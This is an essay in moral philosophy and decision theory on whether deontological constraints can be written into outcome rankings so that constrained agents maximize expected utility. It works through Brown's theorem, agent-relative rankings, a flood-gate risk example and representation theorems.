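# Writing moral constraints into outcomes so that constrained choice maximizes expected utility

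## Constraints, expected utility and what counts as an outcome

In moral philosophy, a constraint is a rule against doing a certain type of act, even to prevent more acts of that type. Someone who accepts a constraint against killing will not kill one innocent person to stop a murderer from killing two. Such rules are hard to reconcile with decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, in which the merit of an act depends entirely on how good and how likely its possible outcomes are. One reply, which philosophers have developed since the early 1980s, is to include who did what in the description of the outcome. If "five people live and I kill one" is a much worse outcome than it would be judged by the number of deaths alone, then a person who keeps the constraint may still be choosing the act with the highest expected utility. Whether this reply succeeds depends a good deal on what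 "outcome" and "utility" mean.

### Constraints and aims

In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore (2021) says that a moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if, on that view, agents must not perform an act of that type even to prevent two or more others from each performing a morally comparable one. The words "morally comparable" exclude a utilitarian prohibition that nobody would want to call a constraint. Utilitarians think that one must always produce the most well-being, so in a sense they forbid one person to fall short of the maximum even to stop two others from falling short. But this prohibition applies only when the first shortfall is bigger than the other two combined, so the acts are not morally comparable.

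Scheffler (1985), whose term is "agent-centred restriction", stresses instead that it is at least sometimes wrong to violate the restriction even where a violation would minimize the total number of violations and have no other morally relevant consequences. Scheffler finds an "air of paradox" around these rules, since if violations are so bad, it seems better to have fewer of them. Yet the judgements behind the rules are common. Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, describes a killer named Belle, who is about to murder two innocent people and can be stopped only by killing a third. Many people think it wrong to kill the third. Some of them accept an absolute constraint, on which the killing would be wrong however many people Belle threatened. Others accept a threshold constraint, on which it would be permissible if she threatened enough people.

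Hammerton borrows Derek Parfit's distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral rules. Parfit takes every moral rule to give people aims. "Each agent must not tell lies" is agent-relative because it gives Akira the aim that Akira does not lie and Mia the aim that Mia does not lie. "Each agent must minimize lying" is agent-neutral because it gives them both the same aim. It remains agent-neutral even if Akira fights lying by punishing liars and Mia by rewarding honest people, because only ultimate aims count. Constraints against lying or killing are agent-relative, so someone who breaks one to reduce the total number of violations is pursuing an aim that the constraint does not give them.

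Constraints seem to contradict act-consequentialism most plainly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* defines it as the view that an act is right ultimately because no available alternative has a higher-ranking outcome. This definition doesn't specify how to rank outcomes. Jeremy Bentham ranked them by total pleasure minus pain, while an ethical egoist ranks them by how good they are for the agent. Killing one person to prevent two killings is right, other things being equal, on Bentham's ranking or any other that is the same for everyone and simply counts killings as bad.

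Portmore sees two ways to keep the constraint. Robert Nozick treats it as a side-constraint, a limit on what one may do in pursuit of any end, even the end of committing fewer violations oneself. The alternative is to give each agent the end of minimizing their own violations, with priority over the end of minimizing violations in general. Portmore calls this approach teleological because it derives what people should do from what their ends should be. Philosophers who write constraints into a ranking of outcomes take the teleological approach, and they need a broad notion of what counts as an outcome.

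### Narrow and broad outcomes

In the narrow sense, an act's outcome is whatever the act causes. Utilitarians have tended to think of outcomes like this, since they count only pleasure and pain, and the bare fact that an act breaks a promise does not change how much of either it produces. In the broad sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as now standard, the outcome is everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. That takes in the act itself and its motive, and also its relation to the past, such as the promise that the agent made last year. An outcome under a description of this kind is act-inclusive. (Where there is no single way that things would go, philosophers speak of the act's prospect: all its possible outcomes together with their probabilities.)

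Broad outcomes allow breaking a promise to count as bad in itself, apart from the disappointment it causes, but this does not yet produce a constraint. Suppose that Abe can keep Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of Abe's own. If broken promises are bad in themselves, then two are worse than one, and Abe should break the promise. The ordinary verdict is that Abe should not, and reaching it requires a ranking of outcomes that depends on who is doing the ranking. Abe has a special responsibility for Abe's own promises, and so ranks the outcome in which Abe breaks one below the outcome in which Bert and Carl break theirs, while a bystander has no good reason to do the same.

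### Expected utility and the four axioms

So far nothing is uncertain: Abe knows what will happen. Real agents mostly don't, and decision theorists break their choices into parts. An act is something in the agent's control. A state is a way the world might be that is not in the agent's control, and a probability between 0 and 1 measures how likely it is. An act and a state together fix an outcome. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, takes outcomes to be full descriptions of the world and its history, "including the fact that you performed that act", so the broad sense needs no special pleading here. A utility is a number that one assigns to an outcome, and it is higher the more there is to be said for choosing that outcome. An act's expected utility is then the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

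EU(A) = Σ p(S) × u(O)

The sum runs over the states S, and O is the outcome of act A in state S.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* applies the formula to a case of Frank Jackson's. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will partly cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If death scores −100, a complete cure 100 and a partial cure 90, then B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best.

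Comparing gambles by expected utility requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are in value, as well as their order from worst to best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with an example. An even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4 has an expectation of 3, which is higher than the 2.5 for an even chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5. If the 5 is changed to a 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the second gamble now has the higher expectation, 5 to 3.

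Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring those distances with gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until they find it as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok then gets 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5. We can choose the zero and the unit freely, much as we can for temperature, so only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

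This procedure assumes that the person values lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that someone's preferences must satisfy four axioms for that to be true.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
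- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B in the agent's eyes.
- Independence: an agent who finds B at least as good as A also finds a chance of B at least as good as the same chance of A, provided the two lotteries are otherwise alike.

People dispute all four. The best-known defence of transitivity is that an agent who violates it can lose money through a series of trades, each acceptable at the time. Continuity looks wrong to anyone who thinks no chance of death is worth taking for ten dollars, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

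Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem.

The theorem takes probabilities as given, whereas Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey later derived them from preferences as well. It provides no way to compare one person's utilities with another's, and it doesn't imply that people calculate before choosing or that utility is pleasure or moral goodness. Most importantly, the axioms govern how preferences relate to one another, but leave open which outcomes to prefer and how finely to describe them. Lazar remarks that "it is perfectly possible to be a consistent moral monster." It should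 be equally possible to follow moral constraints consistently, at least if those constraints allow small enough risks. Refusing to run any risk of killing, whatever the gain, violates the continuity axiom.

### Two readings of utility

In the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Thoma distinguishes two views of what a utility is. Constructivists regard the utility function as only a convenient way to represent preferences, and Savage presents utility in this spirit. Realists think utility measures something that exists whether or not the agent's preferences obey the axioms. Modern realists usually take this to be the strength of a desire. In ethics the candidates are a little different. Lazar uses "normative support", meaning how strongly reasons favour an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "choiceworthiness", which can differ from goodness and can depend on who the agent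 is.

The choice between these readings affects whether "maximize expected utility" is advice at all. Thoma points out that it is odd advice for a constructivist. Someone whose preferences obey the axioms already maximizes expected utility by acting on them, and someone whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to maximize. The advice can then only mean that one's preferences should obey the axioms. A realist can instead work out which act to choose from how much each outcome matters and how probable it is.

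Lazar thinks that a moral theory has to play the role that realists give it, and objects that people cannot learn from a constructivist theory which option maximizes expected utility until they have chosen. This seems slightly too strong, because preferences that someone has already settled in some cases do fix utilities, and given the axioms those utilities have implications for new cases. But the constructivist can offer no guidance on how to form the settled preferences, except that they should be consistent.

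### The flood gate

A warden can close a flood gate and save *n* people downstream, but with probability *p* closing it kills one innocent person in the channel. The warden has two acts to choose from, and two states matter.

| | Closing would kill (probability *p*) | Closing would not kill (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Close the gate | *n* people live; the warden kills one | *n* people live; the warden kills no one |
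| Leave it open | *n* people drown; the warden kills no one | *n* people drown; the warden kills no one |

Let leaving the gate open have a utility of 0 and each life saved add 1, with *n* = 5 and *p* = 0.2. If the death in the channel counts as a loss of 1, like any other death, the expected utility of closing is 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.8, and the warden should close the gate. A bystander with an agent-neutral ranking would calculate it this way.

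Suppose the warden accepts a constraint against killing and assigns a disutility of 50 to "killed by me". Closing the gate then has an expected utility of 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −5, so the warden should leave it open. If the risk is only 0.05, the expected utility is 5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so the warden should close it. This warden will not kill one person to save five, but will accept a small enough risk of killing, and maximizes expected utility throughout.

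In general, closing the gate scores *n* − 50*p*, so the warden should close it whenever *p* is below *n*/50. For five lives, the cutoff is a risk of 0.1. If closing the gate were certain to kill, only saving more than fifty lives would justify it, so the number 50 encodes a threshold constraint rather than an absolute one. This assumes that every life saved scores 1, which the axioms do not require. An outcome that is twice as good need not have twice the utility, and a warden for whom the fortieth life saved added less utility than the first would have a different cutoff.

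A constructivist would say that the 50 restates a preference. The warden is indifferent about closing the gate when five lives are at stake and the risk is 0.1, and 50 is the number that makes the two sides equal, just as 0.75 was the number for Bangkok. A realist would read it as a moral claim that killing someone weighs fifty times as much as failing to save someone, from which the verdicts follow. Few people could defend 50 against 40 or 70, though. Any number between 25 and 100 gives both verdicts in the example, to leave the gate open at a risk of 0.2 and close it at 0.05. Further verdicts would narrow the range, but they would come from the same moral sense as the first two.

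A constraint can also set numerical limits on risk without ranking outcomes. Portmore describes a Nozick-style side-constraint that forbids running a given chance of murdering someone unless the act saves at least a thousand lives multiplied by that chance. Suppose Paola can spin a wheel that is sure to save 499 people and has a 0.5 chance of killing a bystander. The rule requires 500 lives, so Paola must not spin. If each life saved counts as 1 and the killing as −1,000, spinning has an expected utility of 499 − 500 = −1, so maximizing expected utility also rules it out. This agreement is not evidence that the prohibition rests on the utilities.

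The encoding does exclude some patterns of choice, as long as the outcomes stay as they are in the table. Suppose a warden, with five lives at stake, leaves the gate open at a risk of 0.05 but closes it at a risk of 0.2. No single number fits both choices, because the first requires a number above 100 and the second requires one below 25. But if killing someone after running a small risk and killing someone after running a large risk count as different outcomes, each with its own number, then even this warden maximizes expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that if outcomes can be redescribed in this way, expected utility theory is "effectively vacuous" as a standard of rationality. If one can pick the number 50, and the description that goes with it, to fit a verdict one already held, it is unclear what finding a number that fits shows.

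## Building a constraint into the ranking of outcomes

A warden who knows for certain what closing the gate will do doesn't need the number 50. The warden needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, and can then choose the highest-ranked outcome available. Philosophers have worked out quite precisely which moral theories fit such a ranking. Constraints fit more easily than some far more lenient views, provided that each agent may have their own ranking.

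### The recipe

The standard method comes from Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*. It takes the features that make an act right or wrong according to a theory and builds them into the act's consequences, which is called consequentializing the theory. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then the fact that someone has broken a promise becomes a bad consequence. The method so far doesn't settle how bad that consequence is. For an absolute constraint, Dreier gives promise-breaking lexical priority, so no amount of anything else can make up for it. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, describes much the same method, in which whatever bears on the rightness of acts in the original theory should bear on the ranking of outcomes in the new one.

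In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. A. Schroeder (2017) gives the example of an absolute constraint against lying, which becomes an instruction to each agent to treat their own lies as infinitely bad. Lexical priority seems better, with outcomes ranked first by how few lies the agent tells and only then by other considerations. If every lie is infinitely bad, two lies are no worse than one, yet someone who cannot avoid lying altogether should presumably still lie as little as possible.

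The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more mechanical version, the Footian Procedure, which ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. Suppose, for example, that acts are right if they accord with God's will, and that God wills people to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart of this theory ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above outcomes in which the agent breaks one, without referring to God.

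The Deontic Equivalence Thesis holds that any remotely plausible nonconsequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same deontic verdicts (which acts are right, wrong or permissible). *Going Algorithmic* takes this formulation from a 2011 book by Portmore. Dreier defends nearly the same claim, calling it the Extensional Equivalence Thesis. Both theses concern only verdicts, so a theory and its counterpart may still differ on why an act is wrong. Some philosophers reject even the claim about verdicts. Paul Hurley, for example, argues that neither Kantian ethics nor Aristotelian virtue ethics has a counterpart that is both a substantive form of consequentialism and faithful to the original verdicts.

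### One ranking for everyone, or one for each

Counting every killing as bad does not produce a constraint, and no simple change to how bad each killing counts will help. Howard's *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* shows this with a case from Mark Schroeder. Hans, Franz and Jens can each stop the other two from killing by killing someone himself. Let H be the outcome in which only Hans kills, J&F the outcome in which Jens and Franz both kill, and so on. Suppose that a single ranking applies to everyone and that an extra killing always makes an outcome worse.

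- Hans must not kill, so J&F ranks above H. H ranks above H&F, which contains an extra killing. Therefore J&F ranks above H&F.
- Jens must not kill, so H&F ranks above J. J ranks above J&F, which contains an extra killing. Therefore H&F ranks above J&F.

No single ranking can satisfy both. Giving Hans and Jens separate rankings removes the contradiction, because J&F can rank above H for Hans while H&F ranks above J for Jens. Separate rankings also let Abe and a bystander disagree about Abe's promise.

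Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, takes another way out that few people take, which is to keep one ranking for everyone and let the badness of a killing depend on what it prevents. If one killing prevents two others, the outcome with the one is worse than the outcome with the two, whoever the killers are. Assuming that the three outcomes with two killings are equally bad, H&F must then rank above H, so an extra killing does not always make things worse. A bystander with this ranking should want Hans not to kill, and should stop him if possible. Dougherty finds that attractive, because Hans's refusal is then no longer about avoiding wrongdoing of his own. More complicated cases need further principles of the same kind. Dougherty thinks the ranking is possible, though not correct, and its possibility is enough to refute the common claim that a constraint strictly requires agent-relative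 rankings.

### Brown's theorem

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) asked which theories have a consequentialist counterpart, using assumptions meant to make one easier to find. An outcome is an entire possible world, so it can include the act and its whole history. The counterpart has to match the original theory only in its verdicts. "The good" means whatever people ought to maximize, if there is such a thing, even if that differs from its everyday meaning.

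In Brown's model, an agent chooses from a finite set of worlds, each of which would result from a particular act. A moral theory specifies which worlds in the set are right, or permissible. Brown writes R_i(A) for the worlds that are right when agent *i* chooses from set A, and assumes that the theory specifies the right worlds for every agent and every finite set of worlds. A theory maximizes a ranking if the right worlds are always exactly those that rank at least as high as every alternative. Brown defines a theory as consequentialist if it maximizes exactly one complete and transitive ranking, and proves that a theory does so if and only if it meets three conditions.

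- Agent neutrality: the same worlds are right whoever is choosing, so R_i(A) = R_j(A) for any two agents.
- No moral dilemmas: R_i(A) is never empty, so there is always something right to do.
- Dominance: if both *x* and *y* are available, and *x* is right and *y* wrong, then *y* is wrong in every choice of that agent's in which *x* is available.

One direction of the proof is easy, because a single ranking yields the same verdicts for everyone, a finite set always has at least one highest member, and a world that ranks below *x* is never highest when *x* is available.

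For the other direction, Brown constructs the ranking from choices between two worlds, so that *y* ranks at least as high as *x* exactly when *y* is right in a choice between just those two. Since there are no dilemmas, at least one of them is right, so the ranking is complete. Now suppose it is not transitive, so that for some *x*, *y* and *z*, *y* ranks at least as high as *x* and *z* at least as high as *y*, but *z* does not rank at least as high as *x*. Then *z* is wrong and *x* is right in the choice between *x* and *z*, and by dominance *z* is also wrong when all three are available. If *y* were right among the three, dominance would make *z* wrong in the choice between *y* and *z*, where we assumed it was right. So *y* is wrong among the three. If *x* were right among the three, dominance would make *y* wrong in the choice between *x* and *y*, where we assumed it was right. So all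 three are wrong, and the agent faces a dilemma, which contradicts the second condition.

Dominance also makes the theory's verdicts on larger sets of worlds agree with its verdicts on pairs. A world that is right to choose from a larger set is never wrong to choose over a single alternative from that set, while a wrong world is always wrong to choose over some right one. Agent neutrality then extends the ranking from one agent to all agents. The ranking is unique because two different rankings would disagree about some pair of worlds, and only one of them could match the theory's verdict on that pair.

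### Theories that fail the conditions

A constraint on killing violates agent neutrality. Given a choice between a world in which only Hans kills and a world in which only Jens kills, Hans must choose the second and Jens the first. But as long as people can always avoid killing, the constraint need not violate anything else.

Satisficing theories, on which an outcome only has to be good enough, violate dominance. Brown's example is a form of utilitarianism on which a world is right if its total well-being is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative.

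| | Worlds and their total well-being | Well-being required | Right worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | w1: 100; w2: 80; w3: 120 | 96 | w1 and w3 |
| Second choice | w1: 100; w2: 80; w4: 60 | 80 | w1 and w2 |

In the first choice w1 is right and w2 is wrong, so w1 would have to rank above w2. In the second choice both are right, so they would have to rank equally. Satisficing, though undemanding, is harder to capture with the recipe than a prohibition on killing, because its standard depends on the best world available, while the ranking of worlds is the same in every choice.

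Theories with absolute prohibitions can violate the remaining condition. If violating a right is always wrong, then someone who cannot avoid violating some right has no right option. Brown argues that an incomplete ranking cannot reproduce this result. Even if neither of two worlds is at least as good as the other, each is one of the best available if no other is better, and a consequentialist cannot forbid one of the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal to rank three outcomes in a circle, so that each is below another, but this gives up transitivity. Dreier responds that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway.

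In *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, Suikkanen describes five ways of building dilemmas into a consequentialist theory, and thinks each either puts the dilemmas in the wrong places or needs assumptions with no independent support. Suppose, for instance, that keeping promises and avoiding harm are incomparable values, and that both options are wrong whenever such values conflict. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon tells you that if you go, she will suffer twenty years of excruciating pain. These assumptions would make your choice a dilemma, which it clearly isn't.

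### Is there one thing to maximize?

Since a constraint violates only agent neutrality, the obvious remedy is to let goodness vary with the agent. Brown considers a sophisticated version. Two runners in a race both aim at winning, although a win for one is a loss for the other. In a similar sense, perhaps everyone ought to maximize the same thing, namely their own respect for rights.

To express this formally, Brown uses centred worlds, which are possible worlds paired with a person. The fewer rights the person violates in that world, the higher the pair ranks. So the world where only Jens kills ranks higher when paired with Hans than when paired with Jens. Each agent should choose the world that ranks highest when paired with them, and this gives the right verdicts about the constraint.

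Many other rankings yield the same verdicts. Hans compares only worlds paired with Hans, and Jens compares only worlds paired with Jens, so we could move all of Hans's pairs above or below all of Jens's without changing anyone's duties. A theory that maximizes one ranking of centred worlds therefore maximizes many, and it cannot meet Brown's requirement of exactly one ranking.

Brown compares "the good" to "phlogiston", a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought all burning bodies release. No such substance exists, so the name refers to nothing. Similarly, if there is no single thing that everyone ought to maximize, there is no such thing as the good. Brown does not think this makes agent-relative theories incoherent. They just imply that each person ought to maximize something different.

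Giving up agent neutrality is a small loss for someone who only wants to describe a constrained agent as a maximizer. The proof uses agent neutrality only to get from one agent's ranking to everyone's, so a theory that meets the other two conditions still gives each agent exactly one complete ranking. The theory leaves open how Hans's outcomes compare with Jens's, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities don't settle comparisons between people either. Whether the result counts as consequentialism depends partly on how the word is used. Dreier is happy to call it that, and argues that the contrast between agent-neutral and agent-centred theories matters more than the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

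### Howard's first-personal outcomes

Howard is less satisfied with agent-relative goodness. The thought that one may always do what is best is compelling, but critics doubt that anyone has an ordinary grasp of "best relative to Hans". Howard therefore divides outcomes more finely instead of making goodness relative to the agent. This view is called de se consequentialism, after the philosophers' term for thinking of oneself as oneself.

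Suppose you are well off and about to collect a prize when you learn that only one is left. You see a woman in the next queue, judge that she needs it more, and decide to let her have it, but you are actually looking at yourself in a mirror. "I get the prize" and "she gets the prize" describe the same event, but from your point of view they were different outcomes, and you had reason to value them differently. Howard argues that "I kill" and "Hans kills" can differ in the same way, and that "I kill" can be an outcome about Hans only for Hans himself.

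Let I(H) be Hans's killing as Hans himself thinks of it. Hans chooses between I(H) and J&F, Jens between I(J) and H&F, and Franz between I(F) and H&J. A single ranking can put J&F, H&F and H&J above I(H), I(J) and I(F), which forbids all three men to kill. The earlier contradiction depended on ranking J above J&F. But I(J) is a different outcome from J, so a first-personal killing can rank lower than two killings by other people.

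Howard concedes that this approach differs only slightly in form from agent-relative goodness, since one can always attach the agent to the outcome instead of to the ranking. The approach lets "best" keep its usual meaning, but it also makes a killing worse when the killer thinks of it as "mine". Howard admits that this is odd, but attributes the oddness to constraints in general, since on any theory that contains one, what you must avoid is *your* killing someone.

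Howard argues against Brown that a single good can yield a constraint, because different agents have different outcomes to choose from. This seems right, but it does not give Brown the unique ranking he asked for. If the constraint is absolute, nobody's duties depend on whether I(H) ranks above I(J), so more than one ranking will still fit.

### Choices that nobody could face

Agent neutrality excludes a theory only if two people can face the same set of worlds. In Brown's model they always can, because an agent may choose from any set of worlds, including worlds in which that agent never existed. Brown admits that this assumption is unrealistic and may be uncharitable to the consequentializer. If only realistic choices count, there may be no world that two people could both choose, and agent neutrality would then exclude no theories.

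The consequentializer could make do with a single ranking. Suppose two worlds are alike until noon, when Hans kills in one and refrains in the other. Jens may act in both worlds, but the choice between them is Hans's. Jens's own choices are between worlds that diverge at something he does. So even if one world can result from the acts of several people, they need never choose from the same set of two or more worlds. If they never do, every theory without dilemmas satisfies agent neutrality, including one with a constraint on killing. In the case of the three men, a single ranking could put H, J and F below the outcomes with two killings. Anyone who adds that fewer killings are always better needs to say for whom, since that assumption caused the problem.

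Here too, the ranking may not be unique. Brown's proof derives the ranking from choices between any two worlds and tests it on choices among any three. If many of those choices are impossible, a theory's verdicts will usually fit several rankings, so we can require only that they fit at least one.

Dominance can become trivial in a similar way. It applies when the same two worlds appear in different choices, as w1 and w2 do in the satisficing example. But if a world includes its entire history, it presumably includes what the agent could have chosen instead. Then "w1, chosen when w3 was available" and "w1, chosen when w4 was available" are different worlds, and so are the two versions of w2. The satisficer can rank w1 above w2 in the first choice and equal to it in the second. No pair of worlds appears in two choices, so dominance excludes nothing. Brown considers the related idea that a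 world's value depends on which other worlds are available, but rejects both this idea and agent-relative goodness because too many rankings would fit.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, show how general this trick is. They pair each option with the context in which the agent chooses it, so that each pair occurs in only one context. Within each context, they rank the permissible pairs equally and above the impermissible ones. This works for any theory that always permits something, but it is uninformative because the ranking only restates the theory's verdicts. Of Brown's three conditions, only the ban on dilemmas still excludes anything. The theorem therefore limits consequentializing only if something else limits what may go into the description of a world.

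Building a constraint on killing into outcomes is less extreme than doing the same for satisficing. The fact that Hans killed someone is an ordinary part of what happened, and the same kind of outcome can appear on another menu. To represent a satisficer as maximizing expected utility, we have to include the menu itself in the outcome, so different menus never share an outcome.

### Which properties matter, and how

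Dietrich and List prefer to leave the options as they are. They represent a moral theory by a list of the properties that matter in each context and a relation that determines which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties at least weakly outweigh those of every alternative.

Some of an option's properties depend on the context, while others don't. Amartya Sen's example is a polite guest who never takes the biggest slice of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big slice is missing, the guest must take the small one. No ranking of the slices can produce these choices, because the medium and small slices would have to rank equally in the first case and unequally in the second. But we can say that politeness always matters, and that taking the medium slice is polite only when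 the big slice is also offered.

Dietrich and List treat constraints in the same way. In their version of a case from Bernard Williams, an army captain will kill ten captives unless Jim kills one of them. They describe each option by the number of deaths and the killer, so Jim must choose between (1, Jim) and (10, Captain). Two kinds of property matter: how many people die, and whether the chooser is the killer. Any option in which the chooser kills ranks below any option in which the chooser does not, so Jim must refuse. If the captain is choosing, (10, Captain) is impermissible because the chooser kills. The same weighing applies to both men, although (10, Captain) has a property for the captain that it lacks for Jim.

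This theory is not consequentialist by Dietrich and List's definition, because one of the properties that matter depends on who is choosing. They point out that Dreier and Portmore would allow such properties and so would count the theory as consequentialist. Politeness would still not qualify, because it depends on the menu. The disagreement is about which features may count as part of a consequence, and this is easier to see here than in a ranking of worlds.

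We can also represent the same verdicts in more than one way. With ethical egoism, for example, we could say that Jim's welfare matters when Jim is choosing and the captain's matters when the captain is choosing. Or we could say that one property always matters, the welfare of whoever is choosing. Everyone's duties are the same under both descriptions. Choosing between them is similar to choosing between giving Hans his own ranking and giving him his own outcomes.

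The method also does not avoid triviality by itself. If "being option *x* in context K" can be a relevant property, every set of verdicts can be represented. Dietrich and List conclude that we must decide which properties are eligible before asking whether a theory can be represented. The consequentializer has to make the same decision about outcomes.

### Permission to do less than the best

Ordinary morality often permits people to do something other than what is best overall. Suppose you have a severe headache, a stranger has a mild one, and you have the only aspirin. Taking it yourself would relieve more pain, but it seems you may give it to the stranger instead. If the two outcomes were ranked as equally good, you could choose either, but a slight improvement to one would make it the only permissible choice.

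The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how consequentializers use two rankings instead of one. On Theodore Sider's self/other utilitarianism, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better both overall and for everyone except the agent. Keeping the aspirin is better overall and giving it away is better for others, so you may do either.

Self/other utilitarianism permits you to sacrifice your own interests but not to favour them. Suppose you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your moderate pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Giving the tablets away is better both overall and for others, so the theory requires it. Schefflerian utilitarianism, which Portmore developed, replaces the overall ranking with one that multiplies the agent's own utility by ten. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, keeping the tablets scores 10 on this ranking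 and giving them away scores 2. On the ranking that counts only other people, keeping them scores 0 and giving them away scores 2. Neither act is worse on both rankings, so you may keep the tablets. The multiplier of ten is arbitrary, as the encyclopedia acknowledges, and later versions of the theory are more sophisticated.

Brown shows that two rankings of this sort cannot always be combined into one. Suppose that the only people are you and me, and that you can choose among three worlds:

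| | Your well-being | My well-being |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 1 |
| w2 | 0 | 1 |
| w3 | 1 | 0 |

When all three outcomes are available, self/other utilitarianism permits w1, which is best overall, and w2, which is as good for me as w1. It forbids w3, because w1 is better both overall and for me. But w2 and w3 have the same total, so w3 becomes permissible if w1 is unavailable. This violates dominance, as does Schefflerian utilitarianism, according to Brown. Unless each outcome's description includes which options were available, representing these permissions takes two rankings, whereas an agent who maximizes expected utility has only one number for each outcome.

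## From a ranking to an expected utility under risk

A ranking of outcomes settles what the warden should do when the effects of closing the gate are certain, but not whether the warden may run a 5 percent risk of killing someone. Lee-Stronach compares two choices in *Morality, Uncertainty*. In the first, we can secure a society's future happiness by having an innocent child tortured. In the second, we can secure it by running a risk that we will cause such torture. Someone may be sure that the torture is wrong, but strictly speaking, this entails nothing about whether running the risk is wrong.

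### One ranking, many attitudes to risk

Suppose that three wardens all refuse to kill one person to save five. Each ranks "five live and I kill no one" highest, then "five drown and I kill no one", then "five live and I kill one". Let the top two outcomes have utilities of 5 and 0. The third can have any utility *u* below 0 without changing the ranking. If closing the gate saves the five but has a probability *p* of killing one person, its expected utility is 5(1 − *p*) + *pu*. This is higher than the utility of letting the five drown whenever *p* is below 5/(5 − *u*).

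| Utility of "five live and I kill one" | Risk below which the warden should close the gate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.83 |
| −45 | 0.1 |
| −4,995 | 0.001 |

The middle row shows the warden from earlier, who adds 5 for the lives and subtracts 50 for the killing. The other two wardens would make the same choices as this one among these outcomes under certainty, but one would accept a four in five chance of killing and the other would refuse a one in five hundred chance. By choosing *u*, we can put the cutoff anywhere between 0 and 1. We cannot use Dreier's recipe to determine which *u* is right if we have only the theory's verdicts under certainty.

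A representation theorem doesn't fill the gap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the theorem can apply to what is permissible as well as to what someone prefers. But the moral theory must then already have verdicts on risky options, and many theories with constraints have few.

In the thesis *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) concludes that moral theories underdetermine their decision-theoretic representations. This helps defenders of constraints, since a critic who refutes one representation has not refuted the theory. It also means that choosing a representation based on expected value needs a justification. Lee-Stronach's is that our intuitions about risk are poor. People give small probabilities too much weight, for example, and make mistakes when combining them. Early mapmakers relied on explorers' guesses about distance, and maps improved when trigonometry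 let them calculate new distances from measured ones. Expected value theory could similarly extend firm moral judgements to cases nobody has considered.

An example in Lee-Stronach's *Duty and Ignorance* shows how this might work. A manager must dismiss either Max or Mina, and justice favours dismissing whoever is less productive, but the manager has no idea who that is. Holly Smith has argued that theories on which duties depend on the agent's beliefs cannot explain why the manager should find out first. Let a just dismissal score 0 and an unjust one −1. If Max and Mina are equally likely to be the less productive one, dismissing someone now has an expected value of −0.5, while investigating until the answer is clear has a value of 0, minus any burden of investigating. So the manager should investigate unless that burden is more than half as bad as an unjust dismissal. This calculation depends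 on how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't specify.

### Oddie and Milne's argument from equal steps

Even if we know the sizes of the gaps, we need a reason to multiply them by probabilities. A common argument is that maximizing expected utility tends to produce the most utility in the long run. Lazar thinks this argument does not help deontologists (roughly, people who accept constraints and also permissions to do less than the best), because they deny that an act is justified just because acting that way has the best results overall.

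In *Act and Value*, Oddie and Milne (1991) rely instead on a premise about how probability matters within a single choice. As Lazar summarizes it, adding 0.01 to an outcome's probability should affect a decision equally whether the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91. From this premise they derive a commitment to maximizing expected utility.

Suppose an act leads to outcome O with probability *p* and otherwise to an outcome with a utility of 0, and each extra 0.01 of probability adds the same amount to the act's value. A hundred such steps take the probability of O from 0 to 1, where the act's value is u(O). Each step must therefore add u(O)/100, so at a probability of 0.37 the act is worth 0.37 × u(O). With smaller steps, the same reasoning gives *p* × u(O) for other probabilities. If an act has several possible outcomes, and the value of a step towards one of them doesn't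 depend on how likely the others are, then each outcome contributes its utility multiplied by its probability, and the total is the act's expected utility.

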